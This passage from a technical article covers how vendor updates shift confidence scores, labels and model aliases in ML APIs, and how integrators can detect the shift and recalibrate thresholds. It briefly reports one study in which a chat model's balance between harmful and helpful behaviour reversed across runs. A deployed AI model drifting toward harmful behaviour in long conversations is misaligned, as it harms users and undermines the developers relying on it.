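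Both models rank the posts identically, so they have the same AUC, and raising the threshold to 0.923 would bring back the same 2,000 posts. Until someone raises it, the forum may remove fewer violations than before. Say 800 of the 4,000 extra posts break the rules, bringing the total in the queue to 2,300 violations. If the moderators still have time for only 2,000 posts and read them in order of arrival, they get through a third of the queue and find about 770 violations a day instead of 1,500. The backlog also grows by 4,000 posts a day. Moderators who start with the highest scores would still find 1,500 violations, because they would read the same posts as before.

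An OpenAI customer reported a much larger jump. In a post on the company's forum, *Omni-moderation-latest is way too sensitive*, adharbertwork describes checking a few thousand items a day with custom thresholds. The old model, "text-moderation-latest", flagged about 10 a day. In tests, its successor, "omni-moderation-latest", flagged about 1,000, which the customer puts at almost half of all items. Another user replied that the new model's scores are on a different scale and that customers have to reset their thresholds.

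Rescaling may not fully explain the flags. The customer had raised the thresholds several times, and the model still marked many items as true. Custom thresholds would have no effect if the customer's code reads OpenAI's own true-or-false flag. The new model may also rank items differently or catch violations that the old one missed. Nobody in the thread had labelled a sample, so we can't tell how many of the 1,000 flags were wrong. The other user suggested acting only on items that OpenAI flags and that also exceed the customer's threshold, but warned that this could let flagged content through. The customer found the problem before the old model's cut-off date of 27 October, so the forum post is evidence of a migration problem but not of harm to users.

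### Fewer flags and more missed violations

An update can also push scores down. Suppose the forum's new model divides the odds by three instead of tripling them. Only posts that used to score at least 0.923 now reach 0.80. If there are 700 of these a day, 650 of them violations, and the forum receives 3,000 violations a day in total, the three situations compare as follows:

| | Old model | Odds tripled | Odds divided by three |
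|---|---|---|---|
| Posts sent to moderators | 2,000 | 6,000 | 700 |
| Violations among them | 1,500 | 2,300 | 650 |
| Precision | 75% | 38% | 93% |
| Violations below the threshold | 1,500 | 700 | 2,350 |

After the downward change, the forum publishes 850 more violations a day without review. Yet most of the figures it is likely to watch improve. The queue is shorter, the moderators agree with more of the flags, and fewer users complain about wrongly removed posts. The forum would have to check a sample of posts below the threshold to discover the problem.

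For services that transcribe speech or read documents, a high score usually means that no person checks the output, so errors slip through when scores go up. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *HAPI*, found such a rise at Microsoft's speech service. HAPI is a collection of 1.76 million responses from commercial services between 2020 and 2022. It covers six tasks, with three services per task and three or four datasets each, for a total of 63 pairs of a service and a dataset. To separate changes in scores from changes in answers, the researchers compared scores only for inputs that got the same answer both times. Written so that a rise is positive, their measure is

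$$\text{CM} = \frac{\sum_{x \in S} \bigl(q_2(x) - q_1(x)\bigr)}{|S|}$$

where $S$ is the set of inputs with the same answer at both times, and $q_1(x)$ and $q_2(x)$ are the earlier and later scores for input $x$.

On 2,000 recordings of spoken digits, confidence scores from Microsoft's speech service rose by 31.7 points out of 100 between 2020 and 2021, while its accuracy fell by about 1.5 points. An integrator that had people check transcriptions scoring below 90 would have stopped checking many of them, although they were no more likely to be right. On a larger set of spoken digits, the accuracy of Google's speech service rose from 88.5% in 2020 to 95.7% in 2022, but its confidence scores fell by 7.3 points on average between tests. The same threshold would have sent people more transcriptions to check, even though the service was making fewer mistakes.

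Changes this large were not typical. Confidence moved very little in image tagging, text recognition and facial expression recognition. The results show that confidence can shift a lot without a matching change in accuracy, but not that integrators should expect this at every update.

### Perspective API and the studies that relied on it

Moderation scores have fallen too. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) reports new Perspective API scores for about 100,000 web passages that other researchers had scored with it before September 2020. Each passage was split into an opening and a continuation. By February 2023, the number of openings that scored above 0.5 for toxicity had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a 46% drop (the paper gives 49%). Only 232 had moved up past 0.5. The number of full passages that scored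 0.75 or higher fell from 25,000 to about 5,200, which matters to publishers that use a threshold near 0.8, as Coral does by default.

These figures probably exaggerate the fall for ordinary comments. The dataset's creators picked 25,000 passages from each quarter of the score range, using the old scores. The top quarter therefore contained many passages that the old model had overrated, and almost any replacement would score many of them lower. Several of the largest drops were plainly corrections. A phrase defining arthropods as invertebrate animals went from 0.84 to 0.11, and one about an Indonesian football club went from 0.87 to 0.01. Pozzobon's team did not have people relabel the openings, so it isn't known how many of the roughly 10,000 that fell below 0.5 were really toxic.

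The effect on published research is clearer. HELM, a public benchmark that compares language models, used Perspective to measure how much toxic text each model wrote. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same stored text in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The share of toxic output changed for 13 of the 37 models, and 24 models changed rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic. A published method for making language models less toxic also scored better within months, with its worst-case toxicity falling from 33.2% to 23.6% on the same generated text.

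The researchers found no announcement that would explain these changes. Jigsaw ran a mailing list for Perspective updates but said it could not announce all of them. Once Perspective shuts down, nobody will be able to recompute an old score. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets, so that publishers and researchers can compare a replacement with them.

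### Updates that help overall and hurt a subgroup

Most updates do more than rescale. Chen and colleagues found that performance shifted in more than 60% of the 63 pairs, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Many more answers changed than the accuracy figures suggest. At IBM's speech service, accuracy on the spoken digits went from 74.7% to 78.0% in a year, a gain of 3.3 points, but 20.6% of the answers were different. If $g$ is the share of recordings that went from wrong to right and $l$ the share that went from right to wrong, then

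$$g - l = 3.3\% \quad\text{and}\quad g + l \le 20.6\%,$$

so $l$ can be as high as 8.65%. Since 74.7% of the recordings had been right before, an update that improves a service by three points can break up to about one in nine of the cases that used to work.

The losses can also be concentrated in one kind of input. *Model ChangeLists* (Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues, 2024) examined six updates made between 2020 and 2022, three to image tagging services from Microsoft, Google and EveryPixel, and three to language models from OpenAI, Cohere and AI21. Five of the six improved average performance, but across the six, the paper identified 63 coherent groups of inputs on which an update had made performance significantly worse. Google's accuracy for the tag "people", for example, dropped by 17.7 points on black-and-white photographs. For OpenAI's GPT-3, answer quality scores rose on 21.2% of questions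 and fell on 14%.

Because the researchers used software to search for groups with large changes, a few of the 63 may be due to chance. They also measured whether tags were correct, not how scores changed. But the result for black-and-white photographs shows why a new threshold often can't undo an update. A newspaper that tags its archive could lower its threshold to recover missing tags for people in old photographs, but it would then accept more false tags on its colour photographs. It would have to discover that the problem was with black-and-white photographs, then set a separate threshold for each kind. Vendors' notes rarely help developers find such problems. Microsoft described one update to its vision service in February 2022 as bringing "general performance and AI quality improvements".

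A model can also change while its average confidence score stays steady, so a developer who watches only the average can miss the change. Chen and colleagues found that between 2020 and 2022, more than 70% of EveryPixel's answers for one large set of photographs changed and its accuracy fell by over 20 points, but its average confidence moved by less than 3 points.

### Changed labels and fields

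*Losing Confidence in Quality* (Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues, 2019) is good evidence that labels change without warning, but not that confidence scores do. Over 11 months in 2018 and 2019, the researchers repeatedly sent three sets of 30, 1,650 and 5,000 images to the vision services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They sent the two larger sets about every eight days. At one service, which they don't identify, the top label changed for 16.2% of the 1,650 images and 5.9% of the 5,000. Where the label stayed the same, any changes in confidence were around one ten-millionth, which the researchers attributed to noise.

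Two of the services also changed the capitalisation of their labels during the study. Software that looks for an exact match treats "Dog" and "dog" as different labels, so after such a change it would no longer find the photographs of dogs.

A vendor can also remove labels on purpose. On 19 February 2020, Google's Vision service began returning "person" instead of "man" or "woman". Google Cloud's *Vision release notes*, in an entry dated the same day, explain that a person's gender can't be inferred from appearance alone. Code that searched for "woman" would have received valid responses with no matches. New labels can also cause problems. *Shifting Our Awareness, Taking Back Tags* (Barlas, Krahn and colleagues, 2022) repeated earlier tests of vision services after three years and found that gender tags had become more accurate overall, but error rates were still higher for images of Black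 people. In some cases the services had begun to use more tags that guess at things like emotions. A website that displays every tag it receives would have started publishing these guesses without its developers choosing to.

Fields change less often, but the effects can be abrupt. In August 2024, Google Cloud announced a new label model and said the "topicality" field, which rates how relevant a label is to the picture, was now "populated correctly", so anyone who had set a threshold on that field had evidently been using wrong numbers. In December 2023, the text-recognition service began returning the hyphen at the end of a line as a separate character instead of a property of the letter before it, so code that joined the two halves of a word had to change. The most disruptive change is the removal of a field, as when Google's newer models stopped returning logprobs.

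### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The comparisons of vision, speech and language services above cover 2018 to 2022, and most of the models in them are gone. Nobody appears to have repeated HAPI's comparison of confidence scores with today's vision and speech services. There is newer evidence for language models.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (models as offered by a given company) from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and recorded the logprobs of the reply's first token. Logprobs fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so they compared each day with the next and counted a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's usual level. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or a little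 under one per endpoint per year.

None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints changed, while Microsoft's Azure had two changes and xAI had one. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes. Their weights are fixed, but the companies that host them can change the software, the hardware or the numerical precision, or swap in a modified model. An integrator who rents an open-weight model to keep access to its logprobs may therefore find that the logprobs shift.

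The researchers asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, some of the 37 could be false alarms, and the test can detect changes too small to matter to most integrators. The test can't cover models that return no logprobs, so the good result for OpenAI applies to models such as GPT-4.1 and not to its reasoning models.

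Some tests of whole answers suggest larger changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test that Kirgis and colleagues ran twice on ChatGPT-5, two months apart, through the same alias. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second run. A developer who used that alias to judge or moderate conversations could reasonably expect the model's confidence to have changed too, but the test didn't measure this.

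The evidence that dated snapshots change is weaker. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o snapshot of 6 August 2024 to evaluate AI agents. In eight runs in May 2026, the evaluator clearly affected the agents' preferences, but eight identical runs in June showed no effect. The paper concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation. But all eight June results were exactly zero, which could also come from a fault in the test software or in how it read the replies. Chauvin and colleagues tracked the same snapshot from June to December 2025 and detected no change. OpenAI may have updated it since then, but one case with no outside confirmation is not enough to show that the company broke its promise to keep snapshots fixed.

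### Names that lead to another model

Vendors openly move aliases from one model to another. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traced the name "deepseek-chat" through DeepSeek's release notes and found that the model behind it changed across ten releases in nineteen months. In 2026 Google moved "gemini-flash-latest" to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. A developer who set a confidence threshold for that alias in December would have applied it to two new models by June.

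Google has begun to treat some model names with version numbers like aliases, which makes them less safe than they look. In the past, a request to a retired model usually produced an error. But on 8 October 2026 Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was eight weeks old, and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. That day it also redirected requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

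Gemini 2.5 Flash, which many integrators had kept for its logprobs or its settings, seems to have followed. On 18 September Google wrote in its changelog that the 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would remain available until further notice. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects vendors' announcements, has a copy of a Google entry dated 2 November. It says that from 1 December Google will send all requests for "gemini-2.5-flash" to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and those for "gemini-2.5-pro" to Gemini 3.8 Flash. This report is second-hand, but it matches the October entries in Google's own changelog.

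If the report is right, the change affects nearly every way of getting a confidence score from Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- Integrators who used logprobs should expect to lose them, since Google has said that its 3.X models don't return them.
- Repeated answers will vary by a different amount, because Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignores custom temperatures.
- A stated confidence of 90% now comes from a different model, so the share of such answers that are right may differ.
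- Labels that the integrator collected to test or recalibrate the old scores describe a model that no longer answers its requests.

Google's notice lists changes that can break a customer's code and urges customers to update the model name themselves. But if a request uses none of the affected features, the customer may notice the switch to the new model only on the bill, because Google charges the new model's prices.

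Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October as its most capable model. According to Releasebot, requests for Argon will go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December, nine weeks later. A developer who spent a month labelling outcomes to set a confidence threshold for Argon would have about another month to use it.

Redirecting requests is better for most customers than returning an error, because their product keeps working. But an integrator that depends on a threshold loses its most reliable warning. A failed request stops the system before it can act on an untested score, whereas a redirected one returns a plausible answer and lets the system act on it.

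### An announced change of scores

On 1 October 2021, Google Cloud gave users of its text-recognition service useful notice of a score change. It announced in *Service announcements* (2021) that a new model was available and that with it "the distribution of confidence scores of responses will change". Customers could try the new model for 90 days by requesting "builtin/latest". It would then become the default, and the old model would remain available for another 90 days as "builtin/legacy".

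Google also published two graphs comparing the models. One showed how often correctly read characters scored below each threshold, and the other showed how often misread characters scored at or above it. An integrator whose threshold let through 10% of misread characters with the old model could use the second graph to find the threshold that let through 10% with the new one. That threshold would only be a starting point, because Google's test documents may have differed from the integrator's, but most vendors provide nothing comparable.

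What followed was less orderly, as Google Cloud's release notes show:

| Date | What happened | Default model afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2021 | Google announces the new model and a 90-day trial | Old |
| 21 January 2022 | Google revises the new model and adds 90 days to the trial | Old |
| 2 May 2022 | Google switches the default | New |
| 5 May 2022 | Google switches back to fix a bug | Old |
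| 20 May 2022 | Google switches the default again | New |

An integrator who tested promptly in the autumn would have chosen a threshold for a model that Google then revised. One who changed the threshold on 2 May would have had the wrong one from 5 to 20 May, when the old model was back in use. Requesting "builtin/latest" by name would have avoided the switches in May, but the integrator would have received the January revision early. Even with seven months' warning and published graphs, an integrator had to follow the release notes closely and recheck the scores more than once.

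Google gave less information about later updates to the Vision service. In 2023 and 2024 it announced new text-recognition, label and SafeSearch models with similar trial periods, but it did not say in the release notes how the new models' scores or levels would compare with the old ones.

### Silent changes, missed announcements and harm

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change in behaviour or in the system that the vendor doesn't publicly link to a named version and a date. The Perspective changes that Pozzobon's team measured fit this definition, and so do the changes at hosts of open-weight models, if they were real. Google's text-recognition update and OpenAI's change of moderation models do not. Moving an alias to a different version may or may not be a silent update. DeepSeek recorded its alias changes in release notes, but only two of the nine companies that Abraham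 and Bucknall examined publish a central list of which version each alias currently points to.

Integrators can read about an announced change, but they can find a silent one only by testing (see "Detecting a change and repairing the system"). Even an announcement can leave out what an integrator needs. For example, a forum told only that a new model improves quality would have no reason to expect its queue to triple.

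Customers also miss clear announcements. In June 2026 a paying Google customer posted *Production pipeline broken after Gemini 3 Flash Preview stopped working*. The customer's system, which extracts text from scanned documents, had switched to a backup, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, after its main model began returning errors. A log entry in the post shows that the backup also failed on 18 June, because the model no longer existed. Google had announced in February that it would shut down the backup model on 1 June. Because a backup runs only when something else goes wrong, customers may not notice its retirement until they need it.

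Evidence of harm from any of these changes is thin. None of the studies or forum posts counts invoices wrongly paid, people wrongly turned away or website posts wrongly removed because of an update. The closest evidence is complaints about cost and quality. In *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a developer says that Gemini 3 Flash invents answers 90% of the time on a simple task that an older, now retired model did well, and that this has wasted millions of tokens. The developer mentions thousands of log entries but doesn't publish them, so nobody else can check the figure or rule out a problem with the prompt.

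The lack of documented harm is weak evidence that updates do little damage. A customer whose post disappears can't tell that a threshold used to work differently. A company that hasn't kept its old scores may be unable to establish the cause, and one that does establish it has little reason to publicise it. Public reports also favour sudden increases in flags over sudden drops, because someone whose flags jump from 10 a day to 1,000 goes to a forum for help, while someone who sees the reverse may welcome it. Researchers discovered the drop in Perspective's scores because they still had the old scores and could send the same text again for free.

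## Detecting a change and repairing the system

Anyone who has kept old inputs and their scores can send the same inputs again and compare the new scores with the old, as Pozzobon's team did with Perspective. An integrator that does this every night can find a change within a day. The forum from the previous section receives 100,000 posts a day and sends its moderators the 2,000 that score 0.80 or higher, of which 1,500 break the rules.

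### Preparing for a change

The first precaution is to request a snapshot instead of an alias, if the vendor offers one. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine vendors in their sample have versioned model names, but only five document a name that customers can pin. A name without a date can refer to either a snapshot or an alias. Since Claude 4.6, Anthropic has used undated names for fixed models, whereas DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" is an alias.

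Even with a snapshot, the vendor can still change its filters, its hidden instructions or the way it distributes requests among servers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them. At the peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The integrator also has to trust the version name in a response. Abraham and Bucknall found no vendor that lets outsiders verify it.

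Second, the forum should log every decision with the raw score, the model version given in the response, the threshold, the time and a copy of the post. If it stores only "published" or "sent to moderators", it can't tell later which posts a different threshold would have caught. If it stores only recalibrated scores, it may not be able to redo the recalibration.

Third, the code must treat a missing score as a failure. If the forum's code replaces a missing score with 0, the forum will publish every post as soon as the vendor renames the field, because 0 is the best score a post can get. In a system that pays invoices, the same default would send every invoice to a clerk, which is expensive but safe. The forum should count the posts that lack a valid score and hold them for a person to review. A sudden rise in that count is often the first sign that a response format has changed.

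### Building a reference set

For this forum, it is better to choose the 1,000 old posts in the reference set by score than at random, because only 20 of 1,000 random posts would score above the threshold. Several hundred should score between 0.60 and 0.95, where a small shift changes the decision. Moderators then label all 1,000. The set should also include every language on the forum and the kinds of posts that services often get wrong, such as those that quote an insult to criticise it.

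The size of the test set determines which changes the forum can miss. If a change affects one post in 1,000, a representative set of 1,000 posts has a 37% chance of containing no affected post. The forum can add posts later, but it should keep the original ones so that it can still compare new results with those from the first day.

### What to compare

Suppose the vendor replaces the model, and the new model triples the odds behind most scores. The simplest check is to compare each reference post's new score with its old one. Many posts that scored 0.80 now score 0.92, so the change is obvious.

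The forum can also compare the distribution of scores in its live traffic before and after. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI). With $p_i$ for the old share of posts in score group $i$ and $q_i$ for the new share, it is

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

| Score | Share of posts on Monday | Share on Tuesday | Contribution to the PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
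| Below 0.57 | 94% | 89% | 0.003 |
| 0.57 to 0.80 | 4% | 5% | 0.002 |
| 0.80 and above | 2% | 6% | 0.044 |

The total is 0.049. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 counts as stable, so a forum that followed the rule would do nothing while its queue tripled. The index covers the whole distribution, but the forum's decisions depend on a small part of it.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test has the opposite weakness. It measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which is about 5 percentage points here. With 100,000 posts on each day, a gap of 0.6 points is statistically significant at the 5% level. The test would catch this change, but it would probably also raise an alarm every weekend, when different people post.

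For a system with a threshold, the most useful figure is the share of inputs that score above it. If that share rises from 2% to 6%, the forum's moderators will have three times as much to read. The forum can calculate the share without any labels.

The forum needs labels to tell whether the new model is better or worse, and it needs fewer of them if it tests both models on the same posts. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 reference posts go from right to wrong and 10 go from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by two points. A drop that size between two different samples could easily be chance. But with the same posts, the forum can look at just the 40 that changed. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time.

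### Vendor, customers or chance

The reference set and the live traffic together usually show who caused a change:

| Reference set's scores | Live scores | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | The vendor changed the service |
| Same | Changed | Customers are posting different things, or the vendor's change affects posts that the set lacks |
| Changed | Same | The vendor's change affects few live posts, or a change in the posts offsets it |

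The second row leaves two explanations. To tell which is right, the forum can draw 500 random posts from last week's log, send them again and compare the new scores with the logged ones. If the scores match, the posts have changed, not the service. This test needs no labels, but it works only if the forum has kept the posts. The forum should also check its own recent releases, since a change in how its code trims or formats posts can shift scores.

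Some differences are noise, like the small fluctuations in logprobs that Chauvin and colleagues had to allow for. Services process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also run on different hardware. If an integrator's scores come from a language model, a nightly check for exact matches will therefore raise an alarm every time. The integrator should send the reference set several times on the first day, measure how much each score varies, and set its tolerance above that.

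More frequent testing produces more false alarms. Even if the vendor changes nothing, a test with a 5% false alarm rate will go off about 18 times a year if the forum runs it daily and 438 times if it runs it hourly. The forum can lower the rate to 1% and repeat the test immediately after any alarm. If the two results are independent, daily testing will produce a false alarm on both tests only about once in 27 years. But server load can distort both tests in the same way, so waiting a few hours before repeating the test is safer.

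### A server that stops outdated requests

In *Beware the evolving 'intelligent' web service!*, Cummaudo and colleagues automate these checks with an intermediary server between the integrator's software and the vendor's service. The developer gives the server a labelled reference set and some limits, such as the largest acceptable change in confidence, the largest acceptable number of added or dropped labels, and labels that must always appear. The server then works as follows:

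1. It sends the reference set to the vendor, stores the results and issues a "behaviour token" that represents them.
2. The integrator's software attaches the token to every request, and the server forwards the request if the token is still valid.
3. On a schedule, the server sends the reference set again. If the results exceed a limit, it replaces the token.
4. It rejects later requests that carry the old token, with an error code that gives the reason, such as a missing expected label.

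The researchers tested the design with 6,680 images, which they had sent to one vision service every eight days from November 2018 to March 2019. Between the first and last responses, 331 images (5%) had changed. For these, the server found 1,054 confidence changes above the limit of 0.01, with an average rise of about 0.10. It also found 2,461 label changes (1,334 additions and 1,127 removals).

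These counts depend heavily on the limits. In one example, the server rejected a request because the confidence for "sheep" had risen from 0.962 to 0.982. A shop with a threshold of 0.90 would have made the same decision both times. A limit on how many reference images cross the shop's own threshold would produce fewer pointless errors.

Rejecting requests is also dangerous for some products. The paper's motivating example is a system that detects falls in a care home. Its software looks for the label "person", but the service has begun to return "child" instead. Rejecting every request would leave the residents with no fall detection. The server can instead send a warning or only write to a log, and a warning is the better choice here. The researchers hadn't yet tried the design with developers or in a working product.

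### Choosing which inputs to send

Vendors charge for each call, so a large reference set can be expensive to send every night. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Did the Model Change?*, reduce the number of calls by concentrating on inputs for which the service's answers vary most. They estimate the change in the service's confusion matrix, which records how often it gives each answer for each true label. On one set of spoken digits, IBM's speech service had lost 7 points of accuracy, partly because it transcribed more fours as fives.

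Their method, MASA, divides a labelled collection into groups by true label and by difficulty, which a cheap model can estimate. If group $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the collection, the best number of calls to spend on it, out of a total of $N$, is

$$n_k = N\,\frac{p_k \sigma_k}{\sum_j p_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \sigma_k^2 = 1 - \sum_a P(a \mid k)^2$$

where $P(a \mid k)$ is how often the service gives answer $a$ in group $k$. Suppose 80% of a collection is easy, with 99% of the answers the same, and 20% is hard, with answers split 70 to 30. Then $\sigma$ is 0.14 for the easy group and 0.65 for the hard one, and the hard group should get about 54% of the calls. The integrator doesn't know these values in advance, so MASA starts with two calls per group and updates its estimates after every response.

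The researchers tested MASA on 12 real changes in commercial services. It needed 51% to 94% fewer calls than random sampling to estimate a change to within an error of 1%. For Amazon's sentiment analysis of Yelp reviews, it needed 4,500 calls instead of 19,700.

MASA reduces the number of calls but not the number of labels needed, because it can only draw from a collection that is already labeled. It compares answers, so it would miss a change in confidence that left every answer the same. The forum could address this by defining the answer as "above 0.80" or "below 0.80". But with only 1,000 reference posts, it is simpler to send them all.

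### Testing whether a language model is still the same

A developer who builds on a general language model can also test whether the model itself has changed. The developer collects answers on the day they set their threshold, collects more later, and tests whether both sets could have come from the same model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use ordinary text to detect whether a model has changed. They collect a set of continuations from each of the two models being compared, ten for each of 25 Wikipedia passages, and count how often two continuations have the same token in the same position. If continuations agree more within each set than between the sets, the models probably differ. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the test detected a median of 77.4% of alterations such as watermarking or storing the model's weights less precisely. In 2024 the researchers tested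 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

Logprobs make a more sensitive test possible. Chauvin and colleagues average the logprob of each possible first token over ten responses, and calculate the mean gap between the old averages $\bar{a}_i$ and the new ones $\bar{b}_i$ for $m$ tokens:

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl|\bar{a}_i - \bar{b}_i\bigr|$$

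The test then shuffles the 20 responses between the two sets many times. If few shuffles produce a gap as large as the real one, the model has probably changed. When a token is missing from one response, the test assigns it the lowest logprob in that response. This substitution is reasonable for detecting change, but not for deciding whether to accept an answer.

On 290 altered versions of five open-weight models, this test had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for model equality testing. Many of the alterations were tiny, some just one step of extra training, which explains why the older test did much worse here. Hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many vendors, returned logprobs.

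*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a method that works without logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues look for short prompts to which the model gives more than one first token even at a temperature of 0. These tokens are almost equally likely, so a slight change in the model can make it return the same one every time. They found such prompts for 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints. Each test sends five prompts three times each. If each prompt has two equally likely answers, a single prompt will get three identical answers by chance a quarter of the time, but all five will do so only about once in 1,000 tests.

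Researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's changelog confirms one of them, a redirect of requests from one Mistral model to another. The method is hard to use with models that hide their reasoning, or with ones that ignore the temperature setting, such as Gemini 3.6 Flash.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its method is to ask a model to pick from a list of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which items they pick most often. Asking five such questions 50 times each costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses similar one-word answers.

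| Test | What the service must return | New requests per test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Answers of up to 50 tokens | 250 | Detected a median of 77.4% of alterations |
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs of one token | 10 | AUC of 0.92 for mostly small alterations |
| Near-ties | One token at temperature 0 | 15 | AUC of 0.90 for mostly small alterations |
| Choices from a list | A short answer | 250 | Over 99.5% correct on whether another model had replaced any of four models |
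| One-word answers | One word | About 120 | 10.6% false alarms and 10.6% misses when telling models apart |

The last two results are for telling one model from another, which is easier than detecting a small update. An integrator also has to keep its own settings constant. Miao and colleagues found that adding a neutral instruction or slightly changing the temperature could trigger an alarm even though the model had not changed. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes another method, but it requires a local copy of the model, so it works only for open-weight models.

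None of these tests shows whether a threshold still works, because a detected change may be too small to affect any decision. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used model equality testing on unofficial resellers and says that passing the test doesn't certify that the right model is behind the service, because the test covers only the sampled answers. It makes sense to run a cheap test every hour and send the labelled reference set whenever the test raises an alarm.

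### Running both versions and matching quantiles

On Tuesday morning, the forum's queue is three times its usual length. If the vendor still offers the old version, the forum should switch back to it and send a sample of posts to both versions, acting only on the old version's scores. Another company may still host the old version after the vendor retires it. AWS, for example, planned to keep Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days longer than Anthropic did. The forum should test such a copy before using it, because Bruckner compared 34 pairs of hosts that offered the same model and found that in 10 pairs the answers differed about as much as those of different models.

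If the old version is gone, the forum can send logged posts to the new one and pair the new scores with the old ones.

These pairs make it possible to choose a temporary threshold by quantile matching, which keeps the share of posts above the threshold the same. If $F_{\text{old}}$ and $F_{\text{new}}$ give the share of posts that score below a given value with each model, the new threshold is

$$t_{\text{new}} = F_{\text{new}}^{-1}\bigl(F_{\text{old}}(t_{\text{old}})\bigr)$$

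With the old model, 98% of posts scored below the threshold of 0.80. To set the new threshold, the forum scores the same posts with the new model and finds the score that 98% of them fall below. If the new model had tripled the odds and changed nothing else, that score would be 0.923, as in the previous section. A sample of 10,000 posts gives only a rough threshold, so the queue could be between about 1,700 and 2,300 posts a day.

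Quantile matching fails when the order of the posts has changed. Suppose the new model also gives very high scores to 600 posts a day that quote an insult to criticise it. The old model scored them between 0.57 and 0.80, and only 60 of them break the rules. They now rank at the top, so the matched threshold is 0.94 instead of 0.923, and 600 posts that the moderators used to see fall below it, including 360 that break the rules.

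| | Old model, threshold 0.80 | New model, threshold 0.80 | New model, matched threshold 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts sent to moderators | 2,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Violations among them | 1,500 | 2,300 | 1,200 |
| Precision | 75% | 38% | 60% |
| Posts that the old model also flagged | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,400 |

The queue is back to its normal length, but the forum misses 300 more violations a day than it did with the old model. The last row shows the problem before anyone labels a post. The two lists share only 70% of their posts, but they would be nearly identical if the order were unchanged.

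### Labelling and recalibrating

The quickest way to tell which list is better is to label posts that appear on only one of them, since shared posts count equally for both. If moderators read 100 of the 600 posts that dropped out and 100 of the 600 that came in, they will find about 60 violations in the first group and 10 in the second. They will probably notice that the second group consists of quotations.

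The forum can then set a threshold of 0.923 for all other posts and a much higher one for quotations, which restores its original 2,000 posts and 1,500 violations. This works only because the forum's software can recognise quotations. If software could not distinguish the posts that the new model overrates, no set of thresholds would restore the old results, and the forum would have to review more posts, miss more violations, or change vendors.

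If the forum also uses its scores as probabilities, it has to recalibrate them. It can start by scoring its labelled posts with the new model and fitting a new function. But the forum chose many of those posts for their old scores, so they may include few that only the new model rates highly. It therefore needs a fresh sample from each range of new scores. Of 400 random posts that score 0.94 or higher, about 240 will break the rules, which puts the true share between 55% and 65%.

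Once the new thresholds are in place, the forum should record the date and model version and store the new model's scores for the reference set as the baseline for the next comparison.

### Decisions made before the repair

The forum noticed the change after one day. By then its moderators had read a third of the 6,000 posts in the queue, in order of arrival. Under the corrected thresholds, only 2,000 of the 6,000 belonged there, so the moderators have about 1,330 left to read and can skip the rest.

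A change that lowers scores leaves more to repair. In the previous section's example, dividing the odds by three caused the forum to publish 850 extra violations a day without review. The forum has to lower its threshold from 0.80 to 0.571 to treat posts as it did before. If it takes ten days to notice the change, it can search its log for posts from those days that scored between 0.571 and 0.80. There are 13,000 of them, and 8,500 break the rules. At 2,000 posts a day, the moderators would need six and a half days to read them all, on top of their usual work.

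People should check these posts before the forum removes any, since more than a third of them are harmless. It makes sense to start with the posts that many people are still reading, because any harm they do is continuing. If a system hides posts automatically, the forum should start by restoring the ones it hid wrongly and telling their authors. A company that paid wrong invoices should start with the largest sums.

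All of this requires a log of the raw scores. Without one, the forum would have to resend all one million posts from those ten days to the service to find the 13,000 that need a second look.

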